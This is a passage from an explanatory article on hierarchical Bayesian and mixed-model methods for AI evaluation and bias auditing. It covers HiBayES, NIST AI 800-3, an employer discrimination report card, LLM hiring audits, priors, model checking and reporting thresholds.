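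Two government bodies have promoted these methods for AI evaluation. One, the UK AI Security Institute, has a framework and software package called HiBayES. The paper *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tests of coding, reasoning and tool use.

The paper's first example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated success rates of 47% (95% interval, 44% to 49%) and 84% (83% to 85%). Ordinary 95% intervals would be almost the same, at 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, because pooling makes little difference with more than a thousand questions in each group. The paper warns that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than the hierarchical intervals and could mislead, but it is comparing one standard error to each side with a 95% interval, which spans about two.

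On GAIA, a test in which models use tools to answer questions, the models usually either passed a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt. A *beta-binomial* model, which allows each task its own success rate, fitted these data better than a simpler model. An auditor would see the same pattern in a loan model that always approves some applications and always rejects others.

Hierarchical models protect against false alarms by pooling the effects that the auditor wants to compare. According to the UK AI Security Institute's web page on its *HiBayES* framework, the method can compare many models without statistical adjustments. Luettgau and colleagues attribute this to one model estimating all the quantities simultaneously. Simultaneous estimation is not enough, because an ordinary regression with 200 separate coefficients also does this and produces false alarms as often as 200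 separate tests.

*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares several language models with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. Its analysis treats the research papers as random effects but gives each language model a separate, unpooled coefficient. The comparisons between language models therefore still need a correction, and the paper correctly applies Dunnett's test, a standard one for comparing several groups with one baseline.

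In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A very small sample gives a wide interval that can easily contain a narrow one, so weak evidence makes a finding of equivalence more likely. A better test is to calculate the posterior distribution of the difference between the models and check whether it lies within a stated tolerance.

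*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) compares mixed models with simple averages. It uses simulated data and the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks covering graduate-level science, varied reasoning tasks and knowledge in several languages. When the goal was to estimate accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, the methods gave similar estimates. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, simple averages had the widest intervals, averaging several trials per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The mixed model's narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

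Mixed models can also separate variation between repeated answers to the same question from variation between questions. The tested AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging logical arguments. On the table problems, however, their answers to the same question were more consistent and their results varied more between questions. In a bias audit, the same method can separate sampling noise from real differences in bias between applications.

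Both publications demonstrate the methods mainly on capability tests. Success rates on these tests often differ by tens of percentage points, while the biases in a loan audit are mostly a few points. The assumed distribution therefore influences the estimates more in a bias audit, and a method that performs well on capability data may not find small biases reliably.

### Employers and language models as groups of biases

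The closest application to AI bias auditing is a study of human employers. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) graded 97 large US companies using an experiment with about 84,000 fictitious job applications. Applicants with distinctively Black names received about 7% fewer contacts than those with distinctively white names, but the estimate for any one company was noisy.

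The researchers estimated the distribution of discrimination across companies and used it to calculate the probability that one company discriminated more than another. They treated the harm of ranking a pair wrongly as four times the benefit of ranking it correctly, so ranking a pair is worthwhile only if the probability of the right order exceeds 80%. Otherwise, the two companies receive the same grade unless the rest of the ranking requires different grades.

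Kline and colleagues' first version produced three grades. Industry accounted for about half of the variation between companies, so in a second version they estimated separate distributions within and between industries. This produced four grades, which explained 47% of the variation instead of 19%, with about 5% of all pairs of companies expected to be in the wrong order. The number of companies with the worst grade rose from two to five. A loan auditor could group attributes similarly, for example with six versions of gender in one category and several measures of writing style in another. The estimates for the versions of gender would then affect each other without affecting the estimate for formal tone.

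Audits of language models have mostly used separate tests. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, and none remained significant after correction. Martorell and colleagues let the nationality effect vary between language models but still used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. There seems to be no full hierarchical analysis of many attributes in a language model so far.

Pooling could change the results of a hiring audit such as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). The study was modelled on the employer experiment and tested 14 language models with 24,024 pairs of applicants each. The racial gaps ranged from 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names, in GPT-3.5-turbo, to 3.0 points in favour of Black names, in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast favoured Black names by about 0.4 points, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.019, so neither gap was significant after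 a Bonferroni correction for 14 models.

The gaps vary between models with a standard deviation of a little over 1 point, and these two have standard errors of just under 0.2. B is therefore about 0.97, and pooling would hardly change either estimate. Both 95% intervals would still exclude zero, so an auditor who relied on them would report two biases that the correction removed. The results differ because racial gaps of this size are common among the models in these data, while the correction is designed for the possibility that there are none.

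Even here, exchangeability is doubtful, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 and the only one that favoured white names. Gao and colleagues also used a single prompt, so a hierarchical model fitted to their data cannot estimate how much the results vary between wordings.

### Estimating the spread

A hierarchical model needs enough attributes to estimate the spread between them. If J attributes have true spread τ and each estimate has standard error s, the variance of the estimates is τ² + s², and an auditor's measurement of that variance has a standard error of about (τ² + s²) × √(2/(J − 1)). The table uses a value of 1 point for both τ and s. The last column shows what would happen to an estimate of 4 points.

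| Attributes | Estimated spread, 95% range | Pooled value of a 4-point estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 1.7 | 0 to 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.6 |
| 200 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.5 to 2.3 |

Ten attributes provide little information about how much to shrink, so the auditor has to rely on a *prior*, a distribution for the spread chosen before seeing the data. Fifty attributes is a sensible minimum for estimating the amount of shrinkage from the data. A two-group model needs more, because it can learn how large real biases are only from the few attributes that have them. Close variants of one attribute should not count separately towards these numbers.

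Priors that work for capability tests can be too strong for smaller data sets. Some of the HiBayES examples use a prior that makes a spread above 0.2 log-odds unlikely, which is about 5 points at a 50% approval rate. This prior is plausible for a typical bias audit, but it could hide an unusually large effect if the data are sparse. The auditor should repeat the analysis with a prior twice as wide and report any conclusion that changes.

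The same problem arises with wordings. Even if the auditor measured the bias under each wording exactly, an estimated standard deviation of 2 points from ten wordings would be compatible with a true value from 1.4 to 3.7. With 40 wordings, the range would be 1.6 to 2.6. Ten is therefore a bare minimum, and 20 to 40 is better. An auditor who tests only two or three language models cannot estimate how much models in general vary, and so should give each model its own unpooled coefficient and restrict the conclusions to those models.

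### Checking the fit and deciding what to report

Most software fits these models by drawing thousands of random samples from the posterior distribution. Luettgau and colleagues recommend running four separate sequences of samples and checking that they agree. They also recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis, to see whether the prior implies absurd results.

These checks show whether the software worked and the prior is plausible, but not whether the common distribution fits. To check the fit, the auditor can simulate complete audits from the fitted model and compare the largest estimate in each with the largest in the real audit. In the example with a single 6-point bias, a fitted normal distribution would produce an estimate above 4.5 points in fewer than 1% of simulated audits. An observed estimate of 6 would therefore show that the distribution needs heavier tails.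 *Information criteria*, which estimate how well a model would predict new data, can help compare alternative distributions.

Auditors can also check for individual results that the fitted model predicts badly. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) combines pooling with a correction for multiple testing. It fits a mixed model, then uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to flag groups of questions on which a language model did unexpectedly well or badly.

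To decide whether to report a bias, the auditor needs to choose the smallest bias that matters and how probable it must be that the true bias is larger. In the earlier example, both estimates were 5 points and the spread was 1 point. If only biases above 3 points matter, the estimate with a standard error of 0.5 gives a probability of about 99% that the true bias exceeds 3 points. With a standard error of 2, that probability is about 1%, although the probability that the bias is positive is still 87%. The auditor would report the first as a bias above 3 points and list the second as unresolved.

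If a false report does L times as much harm as a correct one does good, reporting a bias is worthwhile when the probability that the report is correct exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 80% for L = 4 and 95% for L = 19. The auditor should preregister this threshold together with the common distribution, the priors and the grouping of attributes.

An auditor who only wants to rank attributes for further study can use the pooled estimates directly. If a report could lead to a fine or the withdrawal of a product, the auditor should use the hierarchical model to select candidates, then test them on new applications with a correction for multiple comparisons. The error rate of that final test does not depend on the assumed distribution of biases.
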